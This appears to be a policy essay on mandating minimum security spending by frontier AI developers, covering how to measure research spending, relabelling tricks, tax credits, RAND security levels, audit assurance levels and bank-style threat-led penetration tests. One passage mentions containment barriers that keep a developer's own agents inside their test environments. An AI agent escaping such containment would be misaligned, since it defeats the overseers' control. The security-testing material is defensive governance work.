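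Developers that own their chips pay no hourly price. Their cost consists of hardware, electricity and buildings, spread over the years they expect the chips to last. Outsiders may not see this cost. For example, Z.ai's published research computing figure covers fees to outside suppliers but leaves out the hardware the company owns.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, avoided these difficulties by valuing computing at the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training. It covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train on that measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that legislators added this condition because the bill's other test, 10^26 operations, would have covered a growing number of ordinary models as computing became cheaper.

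A spending floor treats developers more equally if it values their compute at a market price rather than at actual cost. Suppose two developers each use 100 million chip-hours, one on its own chips at $1.50 an hour and the other on rented chips at $3.00. If the floor is based on actual cost, the second developer's floor is twice the first's, although a thief might do just as much harm with either model. But there is no single cloud price, as Anthropic's contracts show, so a regulator would probably have to publish one for each type of chip. The floor would also fall whenever that price fell, even if the models had become more dangerous.

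### Counting a company's spending instead of a model's

Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid most of these arguments. In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in July 2025, they argue that frontier AI rules should apply to companies above a certain size, measured for example by yearly research spending, rather than to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing.

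They argued that the amount of computing used to train a model had become a worse guide to what it can do since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, because o1 performs better when it has more computing time to think about a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. They also argued that training computing was getting harder to measure. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, for instance, all the computing that serves customers might count as training. By contrast, the set of companies at the frontier changes slowly, and a legislator without a technical background can follow it.

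Their argument most relevant to security is that some risks do not come from any particular model. A developer can fail to guard an important algorithmic secret, or hire somebody who sabotages its systems. The same staff, buildings and networks protect every model the company has, so it makes little sense to calculate a security budget one model at a time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording does not fully solve the definitional problem. It covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building broadly capable models, and lawyers could argue for a long time about which projects have that aim. But a company-wide total removes the need to assign each experiment to a model, a step that allows many of the accounting tricks.

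Ball, who co-wrote the paper, also drafted a federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It counts "GAAP-recognized expenditures predominantly attributable to frontier AI research and development", which include data, staff and contractors but exclude general corporate overhead. Using GAAP, the accounting standards that American companies follow, ties the figure to accounts that auditors already examine. The word "predominantly" is a weak point, because it suggests that a shared computing cluster might count in full if 60 per cent of its work is research and not at all if 40 per cent is.

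The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set federal rules for frontier developers, has a broader definition. It counts amounts attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized". The bill, H.R. 9925, was referred to two committees on 23 July 2026, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

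The phrase about accounting treatment matters when a developer buys chips. Suppose it spends $3 billion on research chips that should last five years. Ordinary accounting would treat the chips as an asset and record an expense of about $600 million a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the whole $3 billion counts when the developer incurs the cost. A yearly floor using that definition would jump in the year of the purchase and drop in the next. Ball's draft leaves it unclear whether the $3 billion or the $600 million would count.

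Both texts add up spending over 36 months, which would smooth out such jumps. But a three-year average lags behind the spending of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that pace, the average is about 44 per cent of the latest year's spending.

The bill also counts security spending in the total, so a developer that spent more on security would slightly raise its own required minimum. The effect is trivial at a rate of one per cent, but at ten per cent the developer would have to spend an amount equal to 11.1 per cent of its other spending on security.

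Both texts include affiliates. Ball's draft covers companies that control one another "directly or indirectly" and treats a 25 per cent voting stake as control. The House bill refers only to control "through an intermediary" and does not define control. Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting slip, but it would weaken a spending floor, because a developer could move its research into such a subsidiary.

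With that fixed, total research spending, defined roughly as in the House bill, looks like the most workable of the four bases. It covers the whole company, gives developers little to gain from swapping computing for people, and does not depend on how the accounts treat a purchase. It still needs a rule for computing that serves both research and customers, and it would raise a developer's security spending minimum for ordinary AI work that poses little danger.

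Developers would also have more reason to understate this spending if it were the base for a percentage than they do under the bill, which uses it only to decide which developers have which duties. The bill's top tier covers developers that spend at least $10 billion over three years and have revenue above $5 billion. A developer that spent $30 billion has no reason to hide $1 billion, because it would stay in the same tier. Under a one per cent floor, hiding $1 billion would save it $10 million in compulsory security spending, and every developer subject to the floor would have the same incentive.

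## Setting the share and deciding what spending counts

In October 2026, California state senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, announced a bill that includes something close to a spending floor. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, his Frontier AI Safety Act would require major AI developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and undergo independent verification. Becker has not named the percentage, as far as press reports show.

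It is also unclear how far the bill has got. KALW's headline says Becker is about to introduce it, but the article says he already has. The headline is probably right, since CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could next propose bills on 7 December. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass. The main way to bring a law into effect sooner is an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. If the legislature passed Becker's bill in 2027, developers would probably have until January 2028 to comply.

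Becker's bill will have competition. At a hearing on 27 October, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of AI bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent testing, state security standards and licences for auditors, but none of the recommendations that CalMatters lists would set how much a developer spends. Anthropic has also sent Congress a draft bill. In the framework behind it, AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research spending above $1 billion helps determine which companies the rules cover (Baker Botts, 2026, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*), but these thresholds do not require any company to spend money.

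The phrase "a percentage of their research" could refer to money, staff or computing power. The reported purpose is safety, so the bill may do nothing to protect model weights unless the final text also sets an amount for security.

Becker compared AI to an aeroplane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, which nobody would want to board. This is a reason to spend more on safety, but it does not help in choosing between a minimum share of 1 per cent and one of 30 per cent.

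### Where other percentages came from

The best-known figure is one-third. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors published in *Science* in May 2024, kept the figure from their 2023 version of the appeal. It called for spending on safety and ethical use to be comparable to spending on making models more capable, and noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had also asked developers for a third in October 2023. Hinton told CBS News in 2025 that companies should use "like a third" of their computing power for safety research. CBS asked the laboratories what share they used, and none gave a number.

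The one-third figure reflects priorities, and nobody derived it from the losses it would prevent. If a legislator used it to set minimum security spending, the illustrative developer would have to spend $2.3 billion, and the total cost to society would be about nine times what it is with no minimum. By the formula in that example, $2.3 billion is the right amount only if a theft would do about $2.7 trillion of damage. Someone who expects a stolen model to cause a catastrophe may find that plausible, but the debate should then be about whether the damage estimate is right.

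OpenAI made the most specific promise by a company. In July 2023 it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years, to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes this as a fifth of OpenAI's compute budget. But the amount pledged was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

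The team apparently did not get even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after the pledge, and one of its two leaders had resigned, writing that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI published no running account of what the team received, so outsiders had to rely on former staff or people who knew them. Becker's requirements to publish the figure and have it verified would address this problem.

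In an earlier version of its scaling policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, Anthropic first set a security standard and then estimated that meeting it would take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees. It has since rewritten the policy. A spending floor reverses that order by fixing the resources first, in the hope that good security follows. OpenAI's transfer of engineers to security work in August 2026 was large, but a transfer alone does not commit the company to keeping any share of its staff there.

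Spending by ordinary companies is another possible yardstick. In their annual survey of heads of security, the research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search found that security took about 11 per cent of IT budgets in 2025. A year earlier they had put it at about 0.7 per cent of revenue. These are averages of what companies choose to spend, mostly to protect customer data and stay in operation, so if those companies spend too little, a minimum based on the averages would also be too low. A bank's IT budget is also very different from that of a company whose biggest expense is a training cluster.

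The table applies all these shares to the illustrative developer, assuming that it has 2,000 employees who cost $500,000 a year each.

| Share | Intended for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of research spending | Safety and ethical use | $2,333 million |
| One-fifth of research computing | Controlling very capable AI | $1,000 million |
| 11% of IT budget, counting research computing as IT | Security at ordinary companies | $550 million |
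| 0.7% of revenue | Security at ordinary companies | $140 million |
| 5–10% of staff | Security at Anthropic | $50–100 million |

The best amount of security spending for society in the example is $90 million. The staff share comes closest, but this is a coincidence because the numbers are invented. The two figures for ordinary companies come from the same surveys, yet they differ by a factor of four when applied to a company with such a large computing bill. A legislator could therefore find a respectable precedent for either a high minimum or a low one.

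### What would count as security spending

Outside tests are the simplest case. A developer hires a firm to break into its systems, and an auditor can look at the contract, the invoice and the test report.

Staff costs are harder to count, because much security work is done by people who also have other duties. An engineer who decides who can copy the weights may also keep the servers running. The law could count a share of that engineer's salary based on timesheets, which are tedious to keep and easy to distort, or it could count only the salaries of people who spend most of their time on security. The second rule is easier to audit, but it would discourage developers from spreading security work among the engineers who know the systems best.

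Software tools raise a similar problem. Every large company pays for a login system and network monitoring software, and would do so even without AI models. These tools also protect model weights, so excluding them would be odd, but counting them means that developers will already meet part of the spending minimum when the rule takes effect.

Secure hardware is difficult to price because the protection is often built into products the developer was going to buy anyway. Some AI chips, for example, can encrypt data while they process it. If a developer buys $3 billion of these chips and attributes one per cent of the price to security, it has $30 million of qualifying spending without buying anything different, and perhaps without turning the encryption on. A better rule would count only what the hardware costs beyond the cheapest product that does the same work, and only if the developer uses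 the protection.

The largest sums are in research that makes a model safer and also more attractive to customers. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers was partly safety research when OpenAI developed it, but it also helped make ChatGPT a product people wanted to use. ARI's tax proposal has a wide definition of what qualifies. Its eight areas include protection against attacks and unauthorised access, but also bias, transparency and "Human-AI Collaboration". A team designing a more pleasant chat window could argue that its work qualifies under that last heading.

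No definition can neatly separate the two motives. A law could exclude research on a model's behavior altogether, or count a fixed fraction of it, say a quarter. The fraction would be arbitrary, but the auditor would not have to guess the developer's motives. Exclusion seems better for a spending minimum meant to protect weights, because hardly any of this research makes them harder to copy.

Some of the most useful protection would not count under any of these rules, because its main drawback is that it slows research, and that loss does not appear on any invoice. If developers could count an estimate of the loss, they could claim almost any amount, so a law would probably have to exclude it.

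### Renaming existing spending

Suppose the floor is one per cent of research computing, so that the illustrative developer has to spend $50 million. It already spends $34.7 million on security and needs another $15.3 million. It could find all of it in its existing accounts:

- $6 million for guards and receptionists at its data centres
- $5 million for the login system that all its staff use
- $4.3 million for the engineers who install software updates

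Each of these has some bearing on security, so the developer can count them without lying. The developer buys nothing new, and the chance of theft stays at about 4.5 per cent. The total cost to society stays at about $258 million instead of falling to $217 million, and the law adds only the cost of preparing and checking the figures. Yet the developer's reported security spending rises by 44 per cent, which a regulator might take as proof that the floor is working.

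Companies in other industries with spending rules have relabelled costs in this way. Relabelling is hardest to catch in the first year, when there is no earlier figure based on the same definition for comparison.

### Rules that make relabelling harder

A closed list is the most direct remedy. The law, or a regulator acting under it, names the items that count, and nothing else does. If the list leaves out receptionists, general login systems and routine updates, the developer can't count them toward its share and has to buy something on the list. But a list soon goes out of date in a field that changes this fast. One written in 2024 to prevent the theft of model weights might well have omitted the barriers that keep a developer's own agents inside their test environment, and those barriers became an urgent concern in July 2026. A developer would then have a reason to cut work on them and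 buy whatever was on the list. A regulator would need the power to revise the list at least once a year.

Another approach is to count only payments to outside firms. Invoices from independent suppliers are much harder to invent than internal cost allocations, as long as the law excludes affiliates. In the example, this rule would stop the developer from relabelling the login system if it had built the system itself, but not from relabelling guards supplied by a contractor, so the rule works better together with a list. However, a developer's own security staff usually understand its systems better than outsiders do. The rule would also push developers to give more outsiders access to sensitive systems, and people with access are already among the main risks.

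The law could instead require a developer to prove that it spent more on security than in a baseline year, for example $15.3 million more. This only works if an auditor applies the same definition of security spending to both years. Otherwise the developer can count narrowly in the baseline year and broadly afterwards, and so report an increase without spending more. It could also lower its baseline by postponing purchases while the bill is still in the legislature. The rule is also unfair to careful companies. A developer that already spent $90 million would have to spend $105.3 million, which is more than is worthwhile in the example, while a careless one that had spent $10 million would comply at $25.3 million.

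Averaging over several years would avoid penalising developers for large security purchases, which are common. Suppose the floor is $50 million a year, and a developer spends $120 million on an isolated data centre in the first year and $15 million in each of the next two. It fails a yearly test twice, even though its total of $150 million is exactly what the floor requires over three years. A three-year test, like the 36-month windows that Ball and the FRONTIER Act use to measure research spending, would let it pass. But it would also let a developer spend almost nothing until the third year, so a law might require at least half the normal amount each year.

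A cap on required spending limits the damage if legislators pick the wrong base or rate. One per cent of the illustrative developer's revenue is $200 million, and a cap of $100 million would bring the requirement close to the best amount for society. Legislators would still need a basis for choosing the cap, and inflation and growth will make it out of date. The law could also cap any one category, for example by letting hardware make up no more than a third of the qualifying total, which would have made the trick with the encrypted chips less valuable.

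Publishing a breakdown is probably the cheapest of these safeguards. If developers had to publish separate totals for staff, outside tests, tools and hardware, a sudden $6 million for building services would raise questions, and journalists or rivals could compare companies. The categories should be broad, because an attacker could use a detailed list of purchases to see what is missing. Newsom's panel recommended a comparable disclosure in another area, asking developers to report how much computing they use to automate AI development.

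Combining a short list that has its own audited definition with a three-year total and a published breakdown would stop most of the relabelling in the example. An auditor still could not use any of these rules to judge whether a $10 million tool was worth buying.

### Paying for security through the tax system

ARI's 2025 proposal would pay developers to spend more instead of ordering them to. It would give a tax credit of 25 per cent for qualifying investments in AI security and responsible development, provided that the developer

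- spends more on AI security research than it did the year before
- publishes its findings, with sensitive details removed
- maintains a public scaling policy

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, would run the scheme. It would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

For the illustrative developer, the credit cuts the price of a dollar of additional security to 75 cents. Its best spending becomes

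best z = (√(0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 / 0.75) − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 41.6

The developer therefore spends about $41.6 million on security, $6.9 million more than before, and the total cost to society falls from $258 million to about $235 million. Most of the gap between its spending and $90 million still remains. To close it, the government would have to pay 80 per cent of the cost of security, because 80 per cent of the loss from a theft falls on other people.

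The cost to taxpayers depends on how the condition about last year's spending works, which ARI's text doesn't specify. If the credit covers only the increase, taxpayers pay $1.7 million in the first year. The higher spending then becomes the baseline, so in the second year a developer that spends the same amount again gets no credit and has a financial reason to drop back to $34.7 million. If a developer that spends more than last year instead gets the credit on all its qualifying spending, taxpayers pay $10.4 million, including $8.7 million for security the developer would have bought anyway.

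Developers could also profit from relabelling spending under a tax credit. If the whole $15.3 million of renamed spending qualified, the developer would receive about $3.8 million from taxpayers without doing any more security work. Under a spending floor, the public would not pay for this deception. A fast-growing developer that reports losses may also owe little tax for the credit to reduce, and ARI's proposal does not specify whether the government would pay out the unused part in cash.

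Unlike a spending floor, a credit cannot force a developer to spend far too much. If the government mistakenly sets a floor at $2.3 billion, the developer has to waste most of the money, whereas a company offered a 25 per cent credit will still refuse a purchase worth less to it than 75 cents on the dollar. However, a developer indifferent to security can turn the credit down. ARI has since asked for stronger measures than incentives. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups called for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

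### When there are too few testers

All these calculations assume that the price of security stays the same when developers spend more. The price may rise in the first years of a spending floor, because only a limited number of people can test a frontier developer's defences.

Suppose ten developers each pay $4 million a year for outside tests, which keeps every qualified tester fully booked. A new law then requires each developer to spend $10 million. Total spending rises from $40 million to $100 million, but the number of testers stays the same, so fees can rise to two and a half times their old level. If they do, all ten developers comply and keep honest accounts, but they get the same tests as before and the extra $60 million goes to the testers.

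Higher fees should attract more people in time. But some will come from the developers' own security teams or from government, which doesn't increase the total supply of skill. Others will work for new firms of uncertain quality, and a developer that only needs an invoice to prove it spent the money has little reason to choose carefully among them.

Independent examiners are already scarce. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* says that no private market yet exists for independent assurance (outside checks that developers meet the rules), and argues that the government should do the work itself until one develops. California has passed a law to give auditors government credentials, but the state does not have to publish the criteria until May 2027, according to Moses.

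A legislator could start with a low rate and raise it on a published schedule, so that testing firms can hire and train before demand rises. The law could also let developers carry money they cannot yet spend well into the next year, so that they would not have to buy poor tests just to meet a year-end deadline. Counting spending on in-house staff as well as outside firms would ease the shortage of testers a little, though developers and those firms would be competing for many of the same people.

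CalMatters reports that Newsom's panel has suggested funding a public computing service called CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors. If California adopted both this surcharge and a minimum for security spending, the legislature would have to decide whether the surcharge counts toward the minimum. If it counted, part of each developer's required security spending would pay for cloud computing for other people.

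## What a security audit of an AI developer examines

To learn whether a developer's security measures work, an auditor has to examine the company's systems and records, talk to its staff, and usually try to break in, because invoices show only what the developer bought.

### Agreeing on the scope and the standard

A developer and its audit firm must first agree on what the firm will examine, and the developer may prefer an audit of the systems it protects best. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with more than 40 contributors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can defend its public product well while leaving its training systems, weight storage or internal code comparatively exposed. An audit of the product alone could be accurate and still mislead people about the company's security. They call this mistake of judging the whole from one part an abstraction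 error.

An auditor who looks only at a developer's flagship model would miss any internal research models, early versions for business partners and weights that the developer has moved to a customer's data centre.

In this example, the audit covers every copy of the weights of the developer's best models, every system that can reach a copy, and everyone who runs those systems. It leaves out how the models behave with customers.

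Auditors need a standard for judging a developer's security. For model weights, the usual starting point is the scale of security levels that RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's security levels

Each security level on the scale is the protection needed against one of five grades of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover. The experts then helped estimate how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker.

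| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protections it adds | Testing it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access only for those who need it | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access | Outside reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | Continuous penetration tests, an elite outside team |
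| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Repeated attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access | A search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

The steps between security levels get larger, with SL3 calling for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. Eight of the 38 methods of theft were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has only worried about criminals may not have considered them. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

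The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. An auditor who reports that a developer meets SL4 is therefore relying on a list of measures that the experts who contributed to it disputed.

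RAND did not intend the lists as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A developer could have nearly every measure on the SL3 list in place and still have its model stolen from a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server, because strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for a gap elsewhere. An auditor can use the lists to decide what to check, but then has to judge whether the kind of attacker specified for that level could still get in.

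### Later work on the levels

The original levels cover only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research ideas and techniques, listing 44 methods of theft and defining five "insight security levels". An auditor would find it much harder to check the security of ideas and techniques than of weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

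RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. The most detailed attempt to change that is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft published in March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

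In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, a model's weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave is meant to prevent theft even if the other protections fail. For example, copying a two-terabyte model over a line that carries one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. But the limit also slows the developer's own work. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

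The draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Its requirements add to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, which should make compliance easier to audit because many organisations already use the catalogue. But the draft would let a company's own security chief or site security manager accredit the buildings, so an outside auditor would have to check that judgment too. It also leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough, but *AI Security Priorities* argues that only government has the powers SL5 requires.

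The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, which shows interest but does not commit either company. Of the three developers' 2025 policies, only Google DeepMind's recommended security levels by number, so an auditor would first have to translate the other two into those levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the levels laboratories have reached are not public.

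### From the inventory to the report

The illustrative developer chooses SL3 as its standard. The auditor first asks for a list of every copy of the weights, every system that can reach one and every account with permission to do so, then checks the list against other evidence, such as storage logs and cloud bills. This can turn up copies the company has forgotten, but it cannot rule out copies in places the auditor could not search. Records of computing use help here, because Brundage and colleagues note that a company that cannot account for its own computing may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding some.

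Next the auditor reads the policies. This alone can reveal a gap, such as the lack of a rule for who removes an engineer's access after a change of team, but a written rule shows only what the company intends.

To see whether staff follow the rules, the auditor checks a sample of records. Suppose staff approved 600 requests for access to the weights last year, and 30 of the approvals lack the second signature that the policy requires. A random sample of 25 approvals has about a 27 per cent chance of missing all 30, and a sample of 60 has about a 4 per cent chance. Sampling is therefore quite good at finding repeated lapses but bad at finding a single one. If only one of the 600 approvals was improper, a sample of 60 would have a 10 per cent chance of including it, and one improper approval may be enough for a thief to get the weights. For something as important as access to the weights, the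 auditor should have a computer compare the complete lists.

Interviews help explain the records. An auditor might ask the engineers on call what they did the last time an alarm went off, and who has authority to stop a training run. When OpenAI's responders let a suspicious test run continue in June 2026, the monitoring had worked, so an auditor who checked only that it existed would have found nothing wrong. Good interviews might have revealed that people were unsure when to stop a run. However, staff may be mistaken or may have rehearsed their answers, and those who fear for their jobs may say little.

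The auditor then arranges a penetration test. For SL3, RAND recommends giving an elite outside team substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and having it test what a malicious employee could do. Instead of taking a real model, the testers can try to copy a worthless file of the same size, stored under the same protection. A successful copy would show that the protection can be beaten, whatever the developer's written policies say, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret.

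After testing, the auditor grades each finding, usually by how much damage it could cause and how easily someone could exploit it. An unguarded copy of the weights would be critical, and a laptop that locks too slowly would be minor. These grades can mislead when weaknesses combine. A slow lock, a shared password and a log that nobody reads may each look minor, but together they could let a visitor reach the weights unnoticed.

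After the developer repairs the faults, the auditor tests again. A retest can show that the original route of attack is closed, but the same mistake may still exist on another system, so the auditor should also ask what caused it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. All three compliance regimes they sketch for AI include corrective action plans, which commit a company to specific repairs.

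Finally, the auditor writes a report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that it state the audit's scope, the auditor's reasoning, and how much confidence readers should place in the conclusions. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the findings. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full text, while the public might get only a summary, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help a thief. Companies can often fix problems before publication, so the public version can make a developer look more careful than it was when the audit began. Publishing the number of serious findings, including repaired ones, would give a fairer picture.

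### How much confidence an audit deserves

The security levels grade a developer's protections. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much an outsider can rely on the audit. The two scales are independent, so even a superficial audit could conclude that a developer reaches SL4.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
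|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
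| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, tampering by hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, records that reveal tampering | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

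The two lower levels require the auditor to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is lying. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 should satisfy even someone who expects the company to cheat. Its designers have in mind both domestic rules and agreements between the United States and China.

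In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets and auditors agreed on methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but described both dates as uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

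The illustrative developer's audit uses samples and interviews, so it comes closest to AAL-2. AAL-1 would be a poor choice for a security audit because it cannot detect gaps between what a company writes and what it does. Even at $1 million, AAL-2 would cost about 3 per cent of the $34.7 million that the developer already spends on security. Requiring AAL-2 audits by law would therefore add little to a large developer's costs, apart from the cost of fixing any problems the audits find.

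Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates. Some of the contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models and could benefit if audits became compulsory. The scale covers model behavior as well as security, and much of the detail at its lower levels is about testing models, so a security auditor would need a more specific list of systems and records to examine.

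### How European banks are tested

Banks have more experience with realistic security tests than AI developers do. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial companies to undergo a simulated attack at least every three years. The European Central Bank (ECB) decides which of the large banks it supervises must be tested. The method comes from the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

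A threat-led test differs from both a checklist audit and an ordinary penetration test:

| | Checklist audit | Ordinary penetration test | Threat-led test of a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does each required protection exist? | Does this system have flaws that someone could exploit? | Could a realistic attacker reach a critical function, and would staff notice? |
| Scope | Documents and samples of records | Often a single system | People, procedures and live systems, sometimes including suppliers |
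| Frequency | Depends on the standard, often yearly | Often yearly | At least every three years under DORA |
| Do the defenders know? | Yes | Often | No |

DORA also requires simpler tests of the systems behind critical functions at least once a year, according to Penetrify (2026), a security testing vendor. The ECB says threat-led tests are less frequent because of their cost and the resources they require.

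In a threat-led test of a bank, an outside intelligence firm first studies who might attack that bank and how, and a team of testers turns the results into a plan. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which applies to the large banks, requires the testers to come from outside as well. They then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team and some of the bank's managers know about the test. If the people defending the bank find out, the ECB may refuse to recognise it.

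Testers have less time than real attackers and have to obey the law. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, and record that it did so. Without this help, a strong outer defence would prevent them from testing the systems behind it, and the bank would not learn what could happen if an employee turned against it.

The testers have four weeks after the attack to report. The defenders, who now know about it, write their own account of what they noticed, and the two sides go through the attack together. The bank then plans its repairs. The test has no pass or fail grade. At the end, the ECB certifies only that the test followed the rules, so a bank could receive a certificate even if the testers reached every target.

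For an AI developer, the most useful part of this method may be keeping the defenders unaware, because an unannounced test is a good way to find out whether people would act on an alarm. The three-year interval suits AI developers less well, since a leading developer can replace its models and much of its computing in that time. In the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI, the government would carry out independent penetration tests, alongside audits and in-person inspections.

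Attacking live systems can crash them or cause data to be lost or disclosed. The ECB therefore expects contracts to forbid actions such as blackmail, bribery and threats against employees, and the control team can pause the test at any time. Afterwards, the testers must remove any hidden access they created. An AI developer would need similar rules, particularly if a failed test could interrupt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

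### The limits of audits, and some remedies

How much a clean test proves depends on the testers. Suppose that before the test there is a 50 per cent chance that a way to steal the weights exists, and that the testers would find it 60 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 per cent

With more time and better access, the testers might find the weakness 90 per cent of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance that it exists from 50 to about 9 per cent. But if only a state's best hackers are likely to discover it, ordinary testers might find it 10 per cent of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 47 per cent.

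Auditors should report how long the testers worked, what help they had and which attackers they imitated. Under RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), the work requires people who have dealt with intelligence agencies. Even these people's knowledge is incomplete, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

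Brundage and colleagues warn that audit results can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their systems. They suggest basing the frequency of each check on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review major changes and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire if any of them stopped being true. For instance, if a developer connected a new data centre to its weight storage, it could no longer rely on a finding that covered only the old one.

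Audits that concentrate on written policy can miss what people do in practice. Sampling and interviews reduce this problem, and unannounced inspections reduce it further because the company has no time to prepare. Mitch and colleagues add protection for whistleblowers, who may know about shortcuts that aren't recorded anywhere. If a company refuses to show the auditor something without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a developer with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating.

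Giving auditors enough access for a convincing audit also creates security risks. An auditor who can access the weights is another insider who could leak them, and one who keeps a list of the developer's weaknesses is a target for spies. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work at the company's premises or on monitored devices, divide the most sensitive material among themselves, and face liability for leaks. The banks' tests use code names so that a stray document does not reveal which bank it describes.

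A company that monitors the devices an auditor uses may learn what the next test will look for. Technology may eventually let the auditor keep the test secret while the developer keeps its model secret. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, have tried software that does this by running the test inside a protected part of a chip, but so far only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

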